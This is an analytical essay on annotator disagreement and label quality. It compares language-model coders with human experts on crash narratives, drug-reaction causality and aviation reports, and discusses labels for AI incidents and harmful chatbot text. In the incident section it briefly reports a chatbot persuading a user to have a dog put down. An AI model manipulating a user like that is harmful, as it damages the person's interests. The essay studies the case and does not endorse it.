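Analysts who learned a scheme together tend to make the same mistakes. If three analysts are each right 80% of the time and all record a code that applies to 20% of reports, the Dawid-Skene model gives a probability of 0.94 that the code is correct. If a shared habit leads all three to the same answer every time, their votes contain no more information than one vote, and the probability is only 0.50.

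Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, show that adding more annotators may not correct errors the annotators share. They studied language models that judge texts and share flaws because their training data and designs are similar. Even if each judge is better than chance, a method that assumes independent errors can keep getting a fixed share of labels wrong however many judges vote. Their method models which judges tend to vote together, and it did better than the standard methods on three real datasets.

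An organisation with a few trained analysts would struggle to use that method, because the method has to estimate each annotator's error rates and a relationship for every pair of annotators. The method also could not detect a mistake that every annotator makes, such as ticking "Aircraft Damaged" after every bird strike.

### A better match with less accurate codes

Developers usually judge these methods by testing whether the new classifier matches recorded codes more often than the old one. That test can favour the worse classifier. For example, if 55% of a group of similar reports are really decision errors and 45% are skill-based errors, analysts who miscode them at the rates in the invented matrix will record 47% as decision errors and 51% as skill-based errors. The test would then favour a classifier that labels the whole group skill-based over one that labels it all decision errors,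 although the second is right more often.

| Classifier's answer for every report in the group | Matches the recorded code | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Skill-based error | 51% | 45% |
| Decision error | 47% | 55% |

An ordinary classifier predicts the code an annotator would record, while one trained with a perfect loss correction predicts the true code. A developer who scored both against recorded codes would reject the correction even though it had worked as intended.

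A classifier can also improve its score by learning how each analyst codes reports. If the developer includes the analyst's identity in the input, the classifier can predict that C will record fatigue and A will not. This may greatly improve its match with the database, but it will not make the classifier any better at identifying what happened on the flight.

A test that avoids this problem needs correct labels from another source. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (2026) therefore uses two tests. The first uses artificial data, so the researchers know every correct label. The second uses about 116,000 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages, which crowdworkers had rated for personal attacks, and compares the results with a separate panel's ratings. The researchers point out that the second test measures how well a method recovers the panel's view, not whether a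 comment really is a personal attack. A test against a panel's fatigue codes would have the same limitation.

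## Language models compared with human annotators of reports

A language model can code safety reports from written instructions, without training on thousands of coded examples. Developers therefore do not need disputed codes for training, but they still score the model against codes from experts or an official database. In studies from 2026, these scores range from below 1% to above 90%, and much of the difference comes from what the texts contain and how people produced the codes.

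### Police narratives of fatal crashes

In *Benchmarking Frontier Large Language Models Against Official Crash Database Coding*, Bharati, Khatri and Bharati (2026) gave six leading models the police narratives of fatal crashes in Arkansas from 2015 to 2025. The narratives average only 35 words. The models had to code six fields for each crash and answer "unknown" if the text neither stated nor strongly supported a code. The researchers compared the answers for 4,194 crashes with the state's crash database, which human coders fill in from the full crash report.

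| Field | Most common official code | Agreement, worst to best model | All six models answered "unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian or cyclist involved | None (87.1%) | 58.2–97.5% | 0.0% |
| Manner of crash | Single vehicle (54.5%) | 53.4–78.8% | 1.2% |
| Intersection type | Not an intersection (80.2%) | 0.5–44.3% | 41.3% |
| Work zone | No (97.9%) | 0.2–9.2% | 81.9% |
| Road surface | Dry (83.9%) | 0.8–1.4% | 95.5% |
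| Light | Daylight (55.3%) | 0.5–0.6% | 99.5% |

Across the six fields, the best model (GPT-5.5 at its high setting) matched the database 38.5% of the time on average. A program that always gave the most common code would have matched it 76.5% of the time, though with a kappa of zero. The models scored so low because they often answered "unknown", which counted as a mismatch unless the database also had "unknown". Only 50 of 25,164 entries did. When the models gave a specific code, it matched the official one in 88% to 95% of cases.

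For light and road surface, the official code probably rests on information that the narrative leaves out. Bharati and colleagues offer this only as a hypothesis, because nobody checked what each narrative contained, but their keyword baseline supports it. This program searched for words such as "dark", "daylight", "wet" and "ice", and answered "unknown" for light or surface if it found none. It always gave a code for the other four fields. Across all six fields it gave codes for 67.2% of entries, so it coded light and surface in only about 1.6% of crashes on average ((6 × 0.672 − 4) ÷ 2 = 0.016). An officer at the scene can see whether it is dark and record it elsewhere on the crash report, so "daylight" in the database and "unknown" from the model can both be right.

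The low scores for work zones have more to do with how the models treated missing information. If a narrative does not mention a work zone, there probably was none, and a human coder might well enter "no". The models mostly answered "unknown", although when a narrative did not mention pedestrians, most of them assumed that none were involved. The instructions did not specify how to handle such omissions, and the models differed most over intersections, where GPT-5.5 matched the database on 44% of crashes and two of the Claude models on 0.5%. A developer could add a rule to answer "no" when a narrative does not mention something. This would raise agreement on work zones to nearly 98%, but mainly because work zones are rare.

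The result for pedestrians and cyclists is much more encouraging. GPT-5.5's agreement of 97.5% corresponds to a kappa of about 0.9 if the model used each category about as often as the database did. Its errors on the manner of the crash included coding 119 of the angle collisions (18%) as head-on. A 35-word narrative may not describe the vehicles' directions clearly enough to tell the two apart.

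The keyword program had an average kappa of 0.264, almost the same as the best model's 0.275. This comparison may be a little unfair to the models, because the researchers uploaded a whole year of narratives, about 500, in each conversation and ran each model only once. More seriously, nobody coded the narratives by hand, so the study cannot show whether a person would have done better with the same 35 words. Bharati and colleagues suggest that reviewers next examine 400 to 600 crashes and judge how well each narrative supports a code.

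### Which drug caused the reaction

In two studies of drug reactions, experts and models worked from the same information. Both used the US Food and Drug Administration's Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS), a database of suspected drug reactions. The researchers rebuilt each case from database fields such as drugs, doses and dates, so neither the experts nor the models had to find these facts in free text.

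In *Large Language Models for World Health Organization–Uppsala Monitoring Centre Drug–Adverse Event Causality*, published in July 2026, three experts used the WHO-UMC categories to rate how likely each drug was to have caused the reaction. They missed their agreement target in a first pilot, discussed the criteria, and reached a kappa of 0.64 in a second. On the main set of 55 cases and 337 drugs, kappa was 0.76. The majority vote became the gold label, and a fourth expert decided when all three disagreed.

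| Model, with its best prompt | Kappa with the gold labels | Accuracy | Kappa between five runs of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.64 | 80.4% | 0.92 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.51 | 70.4% | 0.76 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.50 | 68.6% | 0.88 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.44 | 66.1% | 0.82 |

A program that rated every drug "unlikely" would have had an accuracy of 60.8%, only slightly below that of the weakest model. The last column shows how consistently each model repeated its own ratings, which is similar to intra-annotator agreement. The study compares it with the experts' 0.76, which instead measures agreement between different people. A model can also be consistent without being accurate. GPT-5.4 repeated its ratings more reliably than Gemini 2.5 Pro but matched the experts slightly less well.

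Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the experts' ratings for 90% of the drugs they rated "unlikely" and 79% of those they rated "probable", but only 28% of those they rated "possible". It classified 41% of the "possible" drugs as unlikely and 32% as probable. The experts may also have disagreed with each other about many of these drugs, since "possible" is for cases with competing explanations or incomplete information.

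The best model's 0.64 is further below the experts' 0.76 than it looks, because the researchers compared the model with the experts' majority label but compared the experts with each other. Each expert would have matched the majority more often than they matched another expert, partly because their own vote counted towards it. A fairer comparison would leave out each expert in turn and score both that expert and the model against the other two. The experts had also agreed on how to interpret the criteria, and the models had those conventions only if the researchers included them in the prompt.

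*Expert-referenced evaluation of large language models for primary suspect drug identification* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2026) set an easier task in November, naming the one drug most likely to have caused the reaction. The 50 cases and the expert panel appear to be the same as in the July study, except that the July study added five cases to include "certain" ratings. The November study is therefore not independent evidence. An answer counted as correct if it named any drug the experts had rated highest in that case. The researchers excluded five cases in which every drug had a start date after the reaction.

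Various versions of ChatGPT and Gemini were right in 87% to 92% of cases, and four pharmacy students were right in 87%. The students took about ten minutes per case, while the models usually took less than 40 seconds. One reason for the high scores is that a model can pick the most likely drug without separating "possible" from "probable". Another is that the experts had accepted more than one drug in 28 of the 45 remaining cases.

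The official code in FAERS, which names one primary suspect, matched the experts in only 78% of cases. Jung and colleagues conclude that these codes are often inaccurate and report that the best models did significantly better (p = 0.037). But the best models matched the experts in about 41 of the 45 cases, compared with 35 for the codes. The published confidence intervals show that the researchers counted five runs on the same 45 cases as 225 separate answers, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The person who reported a reaction may also have known the patient, whereas the experts saw only the database fields.

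But some official codes are clearly wrong. Outside their sample, the researchers found reports that listed pegfilgrastim as the cause of a fever with a low white cell count during chemotherapy, although doctors give this drug to prevent that condition.

FAERS may also contain enough cases for the test with hidden rechallenges suggested earlier, and that test could include models as well as experts. In 2024 the database received 6,228 reports in which the reaction returned when the patient took the drug again, though only 30 met the July study's requirements, which included complete dates.

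### Gold labels that change

*Evaluating Aviation Safety Knowledge Extraction with SmolLM2* shows how much reference labels can change while the texts and the model stay the same. Three reviewers read 300 accident narratives from the US National Transportation Safety Board and listed the concepts in each, such as events and hazards, and the relations between them, such as one event leading to another. An earlier version of their reference set had 2,990 concepts and 248 relations. After the reviewers reconciled their annotations, adding missing items and correcting or rewording others, it had 3,763 concepts and 467 relations. The researchers then rescored the saved model outputs and replaced the earlier results.

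Suppose that a model had produced exactly the relations in the final version. At most 248 of its 467 relations could have matched the earlier version, so its F1 would have been no higher than 0.69:

F1 = 2 × 248 ÷ (467 + 248) = 0.69

For concepts, the same calculation gives a maximum of 0.89. This is another form of label ceiling, caused mostly by omissions. Nobody can tell from the final version how many relations are still missing.

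The agreement figures do little to answer that question. Before reconciliation, all three reviewers agreed on whether a narrative contained an event in 94.4% of cases, but kappa was only 0.05. These figures cover 232 of the 300 narratives. The researchers left out the other 68, mostly because one reviewer's annotations carried the wrong case number. Together, the agreement rate and kappa imply that all three reviewers found an event in 219 narratives, only two did in 12, and only one did in the remaining narrative. The three reviewers never all agreed that a narrative contained no event, so there was almost no variation for kappa to measure.

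This low kappa matters little, because nobody needs a program to find accident reports without events. But the high unanimity doesn't show that the reviewers listed the same events. The final reference set contains more than four events per narrative, and the reviewers could agree that a narrative had at least one while listing different ones.

SmolLM2, a very small model, reached an F1 of at most 0.32 for concepts and 0.07 for relations. On 35 of the narratives, the larger Qwen3-8B reached 0.51 and 0.35 against the same labels. Much of SmolLM2's error therefore came from the model rather than from the labels. Neither model's scores show what the best models of late 2026 could do.

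Incomplete gold labels can also make correct answers look wrong. In *Augmenting patient safety surveillance in radiation oncology* (Wang, De Ornelas and colleagues, 2026), four models listed the root causes of 19 published radiotherapy incidents. About 70% of the causes that Gemini 2.5 Pro listed matched the official analysis, but medical physicists who judged its causes directly accepted 92%. The official analysis probably omitted some real causes, which would explain part of the difference. Part may also arise because accepting a plausible cause on a list is easier than thinking of it independently. The study cannot separate these two effects.

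### Texts on which models disagree

If people and models struggle with the same texts, a developer can use disagreement between models to find reports that need an expert. The best evidence that they do comes from political science. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) took yes-or-no coding tasks from 14 published studies, with 100 texts for each. The three researchers coded the texts themselves, without discussing them, and gave 13 language models the same instructions.

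They also recruited five specialists for two of the tasks, which were deciding whether a speech presented climate change as a security issue and whether a World Bank loan condition concerned fiscal policy. For each task, the specialists coded the ten texts on which the models disagreed least and the ten on which they disagreed most.

| Who is compared | Agreement where models disagreed least | Agreement where models disagreed most |
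|---|---|---|
| Two specialists | 93% | 60% |
| Two of the researchers | 93% | 60% |
| A specialist and a model | 90% | 56% |
| Two models | 99% | 57% |

Two people who answered at random would agree about half the time, so 60% is not much better than chance. The specialists' knowledge evidently did not bring them to agree on the difficult texts. The researchers chose texts from the two extremes, so the contrast would be smaller on ordinary texts. With only 40 texts, the exact percentages are also uncertain. But the wider data show the same pattern. In the seven tasks with higher human agreement, the average model matched one researcher on 89% of texts if the other two researchers agreed with each other, and on 66% if they did not. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026) similarly reports that, for conversations labelled by five people, a model's judgements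 matched the most common human label more often when the people agreed.

Ambiguous instructions caused some of this disagreement. For one task, Nakamura and colleagues wrote clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases, then coded the same texts again. Alpha among the three researchers rose from 0.27 to 0.64. This increase alone is weak evidence that the wording helped, because the researchers had written the new rules themselves. Labels from most of the recent models also agreed more with the researchers' labels, which is stronger evidence because the models had only the written rules. Two of the weaker models did worse with the longer instructions.

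### Sending disputed texts to experts

He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, used this idea to improve a coding scheme with 30 labels for what tutors say in mathematics lessons. Six models from different companies first labelled 6,595 utterances. For each one, the researchers calculated how widely the models' answers were spread:

D = −Σ p log₂ p ÷ log₂ 6

Here p is the share of the six models that chose a given label, and the sum covers every label that at least one model chose. D is 0 if all six models choose the same label and 1 if they all choose different labels. If four models coded the runway report as a skill-based error and two as fatigue, D would be 0.36.

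Two education experts then each labelled 60 of the disputed utterances and explained their choices, without seeing the models' answers. The work took each of them a little under three hours. Another language model used the explanations to rewrite the coding instructions, and the researchers tested each version on 4,032 utterances that the experts had labelled earlier.

| Instructions given to the six models | Agreement with the experts' labels |
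|---|---|
| First version, by the experts | 53.4% |
| Final version, by the experts after six more months | 57.8% |
| Rewritten from the experts' answers to questions | 60.5% (best variant) |
| Rewritten from the experts' labels and explanations | 64.9% |

When the experts instead edited revisions that a model had drafted, agreement stayed between 52.0% and 53.7%. Experts' time therefore seems better spent deciding difficult cases than checking a model's wording.

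The experts' total time was much more than three hours, however, because they had already spent six months on the same scheme. The study also did not test explanations of randomly chosen utterances, so it shows that a model can make good use of experts' explanations, but not how much choosing disputed utterances contributed. The same two experts supplied both the explanations and the test labels, so a higher score means a closer match to their judgements.

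None of these texts were safety reports, but the method should transfer best to disagreements that come from the wording of a scheme. For example, in the ASRS scheme that Abedin and colleagues used, crew fatigue can fit both Duty Cycle and Physical Factors. Several models would probably disagree about which to choose, and an expert could write a rule that also settles later cases.

Missing information is harder to detect from disagreement between models. In Arkansas, all six models gave the same answer about light on 99.5% of crashes, because they all answered "unknown". Measured by disagreement, these would appear to be the easiest cases in the dataset. A safety organisation should therefore count "unknown" answers separately and look for the missing fact in other records, or ask the reporter, instead of asking an expert to reread the text.

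Models may also agree on the causal codes that divide experts. They are trained on much of the same text and may share a tendency, such as coding a missed checklist item as a skill-based error regardless of what the crew wrote about tiredness. A researcher could easily test this with Ergai's published answers by running several models on the same 95 statements and checking whether their answers vary most where the safety professionals' did. Until someone has done this, an organisation that sends experts the reports on which models disagree should also send them a random sample of those on which the models agree.

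The experts will still disagree about some reports after seeing them. Nakamura and colleagues propose giving a range for each cause's share of reports instead of forcing every disputed report into a category. If 150 of 1,000 reports clearly involve fatigue and another 100 could be coded either way, fatigue's share is between 15% and 25%. An airline could compare that range with the ranges for other causes before deciding where to spend money. If the ranges overlap widely, the codes are not enough to rank the causes.

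### Whether matching people is good enough

Researchers often consider a model good enough if it agrees with people as often as people agree with each other. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) reports that three experts agreed with one another on 92.6% of labels, and that a language model agreed with them on 95.7%. It concludes that the model works within the range of expert judgement.

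This reasoning is sound for yes-or-no questions if the model and the annotators all make errors independently. A model as accurate as the annotators will then match them as often as they match each other, and a more accurate model will match them more often.

When a category is rare, a useless program can agree with human annotators more often than they agree with each other. The prison GPs in McFadzean and colleagues' study agreed with each other on 92.9% of cases, and each flagged harm in roughly 4.2%. A program that always answered "no harm" would have agreed with either GP on 95.8% of cases without finding any harmed prisoners.

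A model can also agree with people on a broad question but miss distinctions within it. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), a person and a language model made 50 judgements about another model's answers, using five labels. When the researchers reduced the labels to a yes-or-no question, kappa was 0.76 between the person and the model, and 0.68 when a second person later replaced the model. The model therefore agreed more closely with the first person than the second person did, but it used only three of the five labels, while one person used four and the other used all five. In a safety database, a model that did this could agree with analysts that human factors played a part but never record fatigue.

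Low agreement between people is also a poor standard. Nakamura and colleagues found that most recent models matched the researchers about as well as the researchers matched each other. In the seven less reliable tasks, however, average alpha among the researchers was only 0.28, far below Krippendorff's minimum. On one task, identifying emotive language in parliamentary speeches, the researchers agreed 53% of the time, hardly more often than if they had tossed coins. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026), a study of evaluative language, rightly concludes from a similar result that neither the human labels nor the models' labels are reliable enough to train a classifier.

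Nakamura and colleagues argue that quality gives little reason to prefer careful people to capable models. This is reasonable for their tasks, since both had the same texts and instructions and there was no outside standard. But they acknowledge that a trained team would probably have agreed more than they did. The drug safety experts trained together until they agreed well, and the best model did not reach their level. Whether a model matches human annotators therefore depends partly on how well those people prepared.

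A model that matches well-prepared annotators may still share their errors. If annotators and models all record damage after every bird strike, including strikes that caused none, they will agree with each other but overstate how often bird strikes cause damage.

### Annotators who saw the model's answer first

Comparing human annotators with a model is less informative if the annotators saw the model's answers before giving their own. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) tested the effect of showing annotators GPT-4's suggestions in a subjective labelling task. When annotators saw the suggestions, the labels chosen by at least three of five annotators overlapped with them by 81% to 87%. This overlap was at least 40% higher than among annotators who had not seen the suggestions. When the suggested labels were already filled in, all five annotators were also significantly more likely to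 agree with each other. Showing annotators a model's suggestions can therefore increase their agreement with both the model and each other without making their labels more accurate.

*Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025) reports a smaller effect. Two annotators checked a model's sentiment and emotion labels on 40 pieces of text, and agreement was between 70% and 80%. When they worked without the model's labels, agreement fell only slightly and the work took about 50% longer. The researchers decided to keep showing the labels, which may be sensible for producing labels quickly. But two people and 40 texts are too few to rule out an important influence from the model's labels, especially as the annotators had no written definitions.

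A simple safeguard is to let annotators answer first. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project that labelled what texts reveal about their speakers, annotators saw the model's output only after recording an initial judgement. The researchers could then measure independent agreement and still use the model to find omissions. For example, the annotators overlooked that an Italian speaker who said a dish did not look vegetarian was probably a vegetarian, but the model's output included this inference.

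An expert then reviewed labels where the people and the model had disagreed. This is an efficient way to find mistakes, but it biases any later score in the model's favour. Suppose a model and an analyst differ on 100 of 1,000 yes-or-no codes, and an expert who reviews those 100 sides with the model on 40. The model's agreement with the labels rises from 90% to 94% after the corrections. Its score could not have fallen, because the expert never reviewed the other 900 codes, where both might have made the same mistake. If the expert also reviewed a random 100 of those 900, without seeing either answer, the project could estimate how many shared mistakes remained.

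## Labels for AI incidents and harmful AI text

Researchers also collect reports of harm from AI systems and code them with schemes much like those for aircraft accidents. Developers need labels, usually "safe" or "unsafe", for the text that an AI system receives or writes. Annotators disagree about both the incident codes and the text labels, and their labels determine published figures such as how often a chatbot gives a dangerous answer.

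### Incident reports from the news

Most research on AI incidents uses three public collections. Editors maintain the AI Incident Database (AIID) and the AIAAIC Repository, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that groups news stories about the same event. The records rely mainly on journalism, lawsuits and other public documents, so an annotator usually works from an outsider's account.

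Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, explain that some facts about an incident, such as how a company had configured its system, exist but are not public, while others are permanently lost, for example because someone deleted the logs. It may also be impossible to establish whether the harm would have happened without the AI system, as with tiredness in the runway report. Better definitions, examples and procedures reduced the variation between annotators but did not eliminate it, partly because people bring different personal and cultural experience to the task.

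One of the AIID's coding schemes has annotators mark each technical cause as "known" or "potential" and save the passage and reasoning behind the label. Other projects adopt a fixed rule for unclear reports. The two annotators in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) assumed the worst whenever a report left the harm unclear. When a chatbot persuaded a user to have a dog put down, they coded the case as if the decision had been wrong and had seriously harmed the user. A 2026 codebook instead has annotators code only harm that the sources report. Either rule can produce consistent labels, but counts of harm from the two projects are not comparable.

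### Two language models and one codebook

That codebook comes from *Whose Risks Count?* by Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), a study of whether companies had warned investors about the kinds of harm their AI systems later caused. They assembled 9,001 incidents from the three collections. For 1,901 of these, they could compare the incident with the company's filings to the US financial regulator before and after it.

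Claude Opus 5.5 coded every incident and had to support each label with a quotation. A smaller model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, independently coded a tenth of the incidents, and the researchers settled the disagreements by hand. They repeated the comparison three times.

| Label | Kappa between the two models |
|---|---|
| Type of risk (24 options) | 0.88–0.90 |
| Who was harmed | 0.76–0.83 |
| Where the harm arose (the system, its use or wider society) | 0.73–0.80 |
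| Who provided the system | 0.86–0.92 |
| Who deployed it | 0.66–0.84 |

On 100 incidents, kappa between Opus 5.5 and a human coder was 0.92 across the labels. That is much higher than most of the figures for accident causes, but it reflects only one human coder, and a combined figure can hide poor agreement on a single label. The two models also come from the same company and may share tendencies.

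Agreement is also high because the codebook has rules for close calls. If a campaign, a state or a political group spread a fabricated political video, the coder must choose "disinformation, surveillance, and influence at scale". If nobody knows who was behind it, the coder must choose "false or misleading information". The rule is easy to follow, but two videos that did the same damage can get different codes.

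In this study, the choice between labeling an incident as disinformation or as false information very often determines whether the company appears to have warned about it. The researchers counted an incident as disclosed if a filing mentioned the same type of risk. Companies often warn investors about inaccurate output but almost never about disinformation, so 97% of the disinformation incidents counted as never disclosed, compared with well under half of those involving false information.

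Allmendinger and colleagues tested how much their result depends on the scheme. With all 24 types of risk, companies had failed to disclose 50% of the incidents. The figure fell to 42% with seven broader groups, and to 26% when any mention of harm from AI counted as a match. The 50% figure therefore partly reflects how finely the scheme divides harm.

### What went wrong, according to people

In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) had two team members code each of 1,331 incidents involving children, after a pilot phase, and resolve their differences by consensus. On a random 150 incidents, before discussion, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.73 for the category of harm and 0.67 for the "failure mode", the mechanism most directly involved. Kappa was 0.58 for a flag marking cases in which the harm might not have fully occurred. As in the hospital and accident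 studies, agreement was lower on the cause of an incident than on the type of event or harm.

One of their examples resembles the runway report. A weapons detector at a school near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. Each incident gets only one failure mode, and the researchers coded this one as a reliability failure. They noted that nobody had to confirm the alarm before police responded, but their counts leave this out. They write that the model's error was ordinary and that the severity came from the procedure around it, so a second annotator could reasonably have coded the procedure as the failure.

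Jiao and colleagues conclude that harm to children is associated more with misuse, poor governance and the setting in which people use a system than with defects in models. They call this provisional because of the alpha of 0.67. The conclusion may be more reliable than that figure suggests, because annotators had most trouble separating improper from malicious use, and breaches of governance rules from breaches of a setting's norms. Neither confusion would lead them to label a misuse or governance failure as a model defect. Cases like the school's cast more doubt on the conclusion, and the published alpha does not show how common they are.

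Causes are easier to code when the annotators know the system and the categories are technical. In *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025), engineers sorted AI service failures into four groups, including infrastructure and model configuration. When the researchers had 31 incidents labelled again, kappa was 0.89. With so few incidents, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 0.75 to 1.00.

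The reliability of labels also depends on the style of the source. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) used three language models to classify 6,297 security advisories and 342 news-style records from AIAAIC. It treats its counts for the AIAAIC categories as the less reliable ones.

### One incident or thousands

Annotators of AI incidents must also decide what counts as one incident. A Dutch algorithm contributed to false accusations of benefits fraud against many families over several years. Paeth and colleagues ask whether a database should record this as one incident or as a separate incident for each family.

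The choice of what to count can affect a trend more than disagreement about categories. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, wanted to count conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. Their language model found two matching AIID entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. It estimated that the 12 entries covered between 10,014 and 110,025 conversations. Six were about individuals and three about safety tests, so most of the total probably comes from the other three, which each summarise many cases. The problem grew sixfold in a year when measured in entries, but at least five-thousandfold when measured in conversations.

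### BeaverTails and the 10% to 20%

Annotators of harmful text can read everything they have to label. BeaverTails is a widely used dataset of questions to chatbots and the chatbots' answers, with each question and answer labelled together as safe or unsafe. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) had five language models label the answers in the BeaverTails category for drugs, weapons and banned substances. They used two versions of GPT-4o and three small Qwen models, all well behind the best models of 2026. Any two of the models disagreed on 10% to 20% of the items.

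The researchers add that 3,000 to 6,000 labels could change if different people relabeled BeaverTails, though nobody has tried this. They applied the models' disagreement rate to about 30,000 items, reasoning that people disagreed more than models did in earlier studies. But the rate comes from one category, which may not represent the whole dataset. The estimate also compares individual annotators, whereas Oesterling and colleagues cite BeaverTails as an example of a dataset that uses majority votes.

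Majority votes are more stable than individual labels. If every annotator independently gives an item's usual label 90% of the time, two annotators disagree on 18% of items, while two three-person majority votes disagree on about 5%. The advantage is smaller if the disagreement is concentrated on a few texts that divide people evenly. The figure of 3,000 to 6,000 therefore justifies running the experiment but can't replace its result.

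### Inferring an annotator's rules

Oesterling and colleagues mainly wanted to find out why annotators disagree without asking them to explain every label. Their method infers each annotator's implicit policy, meaning the rules that the annotator seems to follow, from the labels alone:

1. GPT-4o lists the words and phrases in the dataset that bear on safety. After merging similar ones, the researchers have 483 concepts, such as "ammunition".
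2. Software marks which concepts occur in each text, about ten on average. It records only that a text mentions a weapon, for example, not whether the mention is harmful.
3. For each annotator, a simple model learns to predict the labels from the concepts. One version adds up weights, and another learns rules such as "unsafe if the text contains both of these concepts". Both treat a text as safe unless some concept counts against it.
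4. The researchers compare the rules learned for different annotators.

To test the method, the researchers told GPT-4o to label texts once as an annotator who considers weapons safe and once as one who considers drugs safe. The rules that the method inferred from the labels correctly showed this difference.

On the BeaverTails items, the inferred policies predicted the five models' labels incorrectly 17% to 29% of the time, at least as often as most pairs of models disagreed. A difference between two inferred policies may therefore come from these errors rather than from the annotators. The researchers partly addressed this by editing texts to remove the concepts that an inferred policy relied on. The annotating models often changed their labels in response, as they should if the policy was right.

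### Who the annotators are

The best-known dataset on annotators' backgrounds is DICES, from 2023. In the version that Oesterling and colleagues reanalysed, 123 people each rated the same 350 chatbot conversations, and safety experts supplied gold labels.

Judging from the inferred policies, raters seem to have disagreed with the experts for several reasons. Some called a conversation unsafe because the user had written something harmful, although the task was to judge the chatbot's reply. Clearer instructions would probably fix this misunderstanding. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing, or asked a friendly follow-up question about a harmful topic. The experts had labelled such replies safe, but the instructions did not make clear whether they were, so it is hard to call these raters wrong.

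Oesterling and colleagues also inferred a policy for each demographic group from the group's majority labels. In one conversation, a user insisted that the Earth was flat, and the chatbot replied warmly and then asked about Mount Everest. Millennial raters judged this reply unsafe, whereas older raters were more likely to accept it. In another, the chatbot suggested tea for a cough, which could pass for medical advice. College-educated raters called the advice unsafe, and those with at most a high school education called it safe.

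Each example rests on a single conversation, and the researchers do not claim that age or education caused the difference. But the examples show why the choice of raters matters, since a project that recruited only graduates could get high agreement and different gold labels.

### Relabelling borderline prompts

In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) had six university students relabel prompts from WildGuardMix, an existing dataset of chatbot prompts. The researchers chose prompts to which a group of classifiers had given a probability of harm between 0.35 and 0.65. The students described what the user wanted and judged whether the prompt was harmful, without seeing the original label.

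Kappa between the students was 0.55. If about half of the prompts were harmful, two students disagreed on between a fifth and a quarter of all the prompts. The prompts were selected because they were hard, so agreement on ordinary prompts should be higher.

The students' labels differed from the original ones on 27.5% of the prompts. The students disagreed with each other almost as often, so this figure does not measure the share of errors in the original dataset.

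To compare the two sets of labels, Ferrao and colleagues trained the same classifier on the same prompts with each set. Average F1 on held-out data rose from 0.800 with the original labels to 0.811 with the students' labels, and to 0.822 when the classifier also learned from the students' descriptions of what users wanted. They conclude that the new labels are a better training signal, but an improvement of 0.011 is weak evidence for this. Another of their classifiers scored 0.818 with a 95% confidence interval of 0.807 to 0.830, so the difference could well be due to chance. The score also moved surprisingly little given that more than a quarter of the labels had changed.

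### Labels from models, checked by people

In some newer datasets, models label the texts and people check the labels. *BABELSAFE* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 51,000 prompts and responses in 13 language settings, with rules taken from sources such as the EU AI Act. Five language models judged whether each text broke a particular rule, and the researchers kept the text only if at least four of them agreed. This removes many of the texts that people would probably dispute too.

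They then recruited native speakers through Prolific, a website for paid study participants. Ten people judged each sampled text against the same rule.

| Type of text | Individual judgements that matched the dataset's label |
|---|---|
| Simple prompts | 88.1% |
| Prompts rewritten to hide or mimic a violation | 82.8% |
| Prompts with an added attack on the safety filter | 82.8% |
| Chatbot responses | 72.6% |

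The researchers had deliberately made the responses borderline. The majority vote of the ten annotators matched the label for 82.7% of them, with ties counted as mismatches.

If annotators differed from the label only through occasional slips, a majority vote should help more than this. If each annotator independently had a 72.6% chance of matching the label on every response, the majority would match it about 89% of the time. The lower figure suggests that the mismatches are concentrated on particular responses, where many people read the text or the rule differently from the models. Those responses would be the ones to show to a lawyer, who might side with the annotators or the models.

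### Crowd workers and accident analysts

Zhao and colleagues told their crowd workers that the task required no expertise, whereas accident researchers usually recruit pilots, controllers or safety professionals and train them in a coding scheme. If half of the sampled responses were unsafe, the 72.6% match in Zhao's study corresponds to a kappa of about 0.45, compared with the 0.67 that Ergai's safety professionals reached after a two-day course. The crowd workers' lack of expertise could explain the lower agreement, but so could the harder texts, since Ergai had edited the statements to be clear and Zhao and colleagues had made theirs hard. A fair test would require giving the same texts to both kinds of annotator.

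The tasks also differ in what training can achieve. Whether a response breaks a rule depends mostly on the text and the wording of the rule. If annotators disagree about changes of subject, the developer can settle the matter by adding a sentence to the rule. Rewording a rule can't settle whether tiredness caused a missed checklist item, because that depends on what happened.

Some judgements about harmful text do depend on facts outside it. The students in Ferrao and colleagues' study had to guess what a user wanted because they could not ask the user. Whether instructions for making a poison are dangerous depends on whether they would work, which a toxicologist can judge much better than a crowd worker. A majority of ten lay annotators could easily be wrong about such texts.

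### What happens to the unsafe rate

Developers often summarise a chatbot's safety as the share of its answers that an annotator or a model labels unsafe. Let u be the true share, s the chance that the judge flags an unsafe answer, and t the chance that it passes a safe one. The reported rate is then

r = us + (1 − u)(1 − t)

The table assumes a judge that catches 80% of unsafe answers and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones.

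| True unsafe rate | Reported unsafe rate |
|---|---|
| 1% | 5.8% |
| 5% | 8.8% |
| 20% | 20.0% |
| 40% | 35.0% |

When 20% of answers are unsafe, the judge's missed unsafe answers and false alarms cancel out. Below that, the judge reports too high a rate, for the same reason that labels for rare categories contain so many false alarms. If a developer cut the true rate from 5% to 1%, removing four-fifths of the unsafe answers, the reported rate would fall by only a third.

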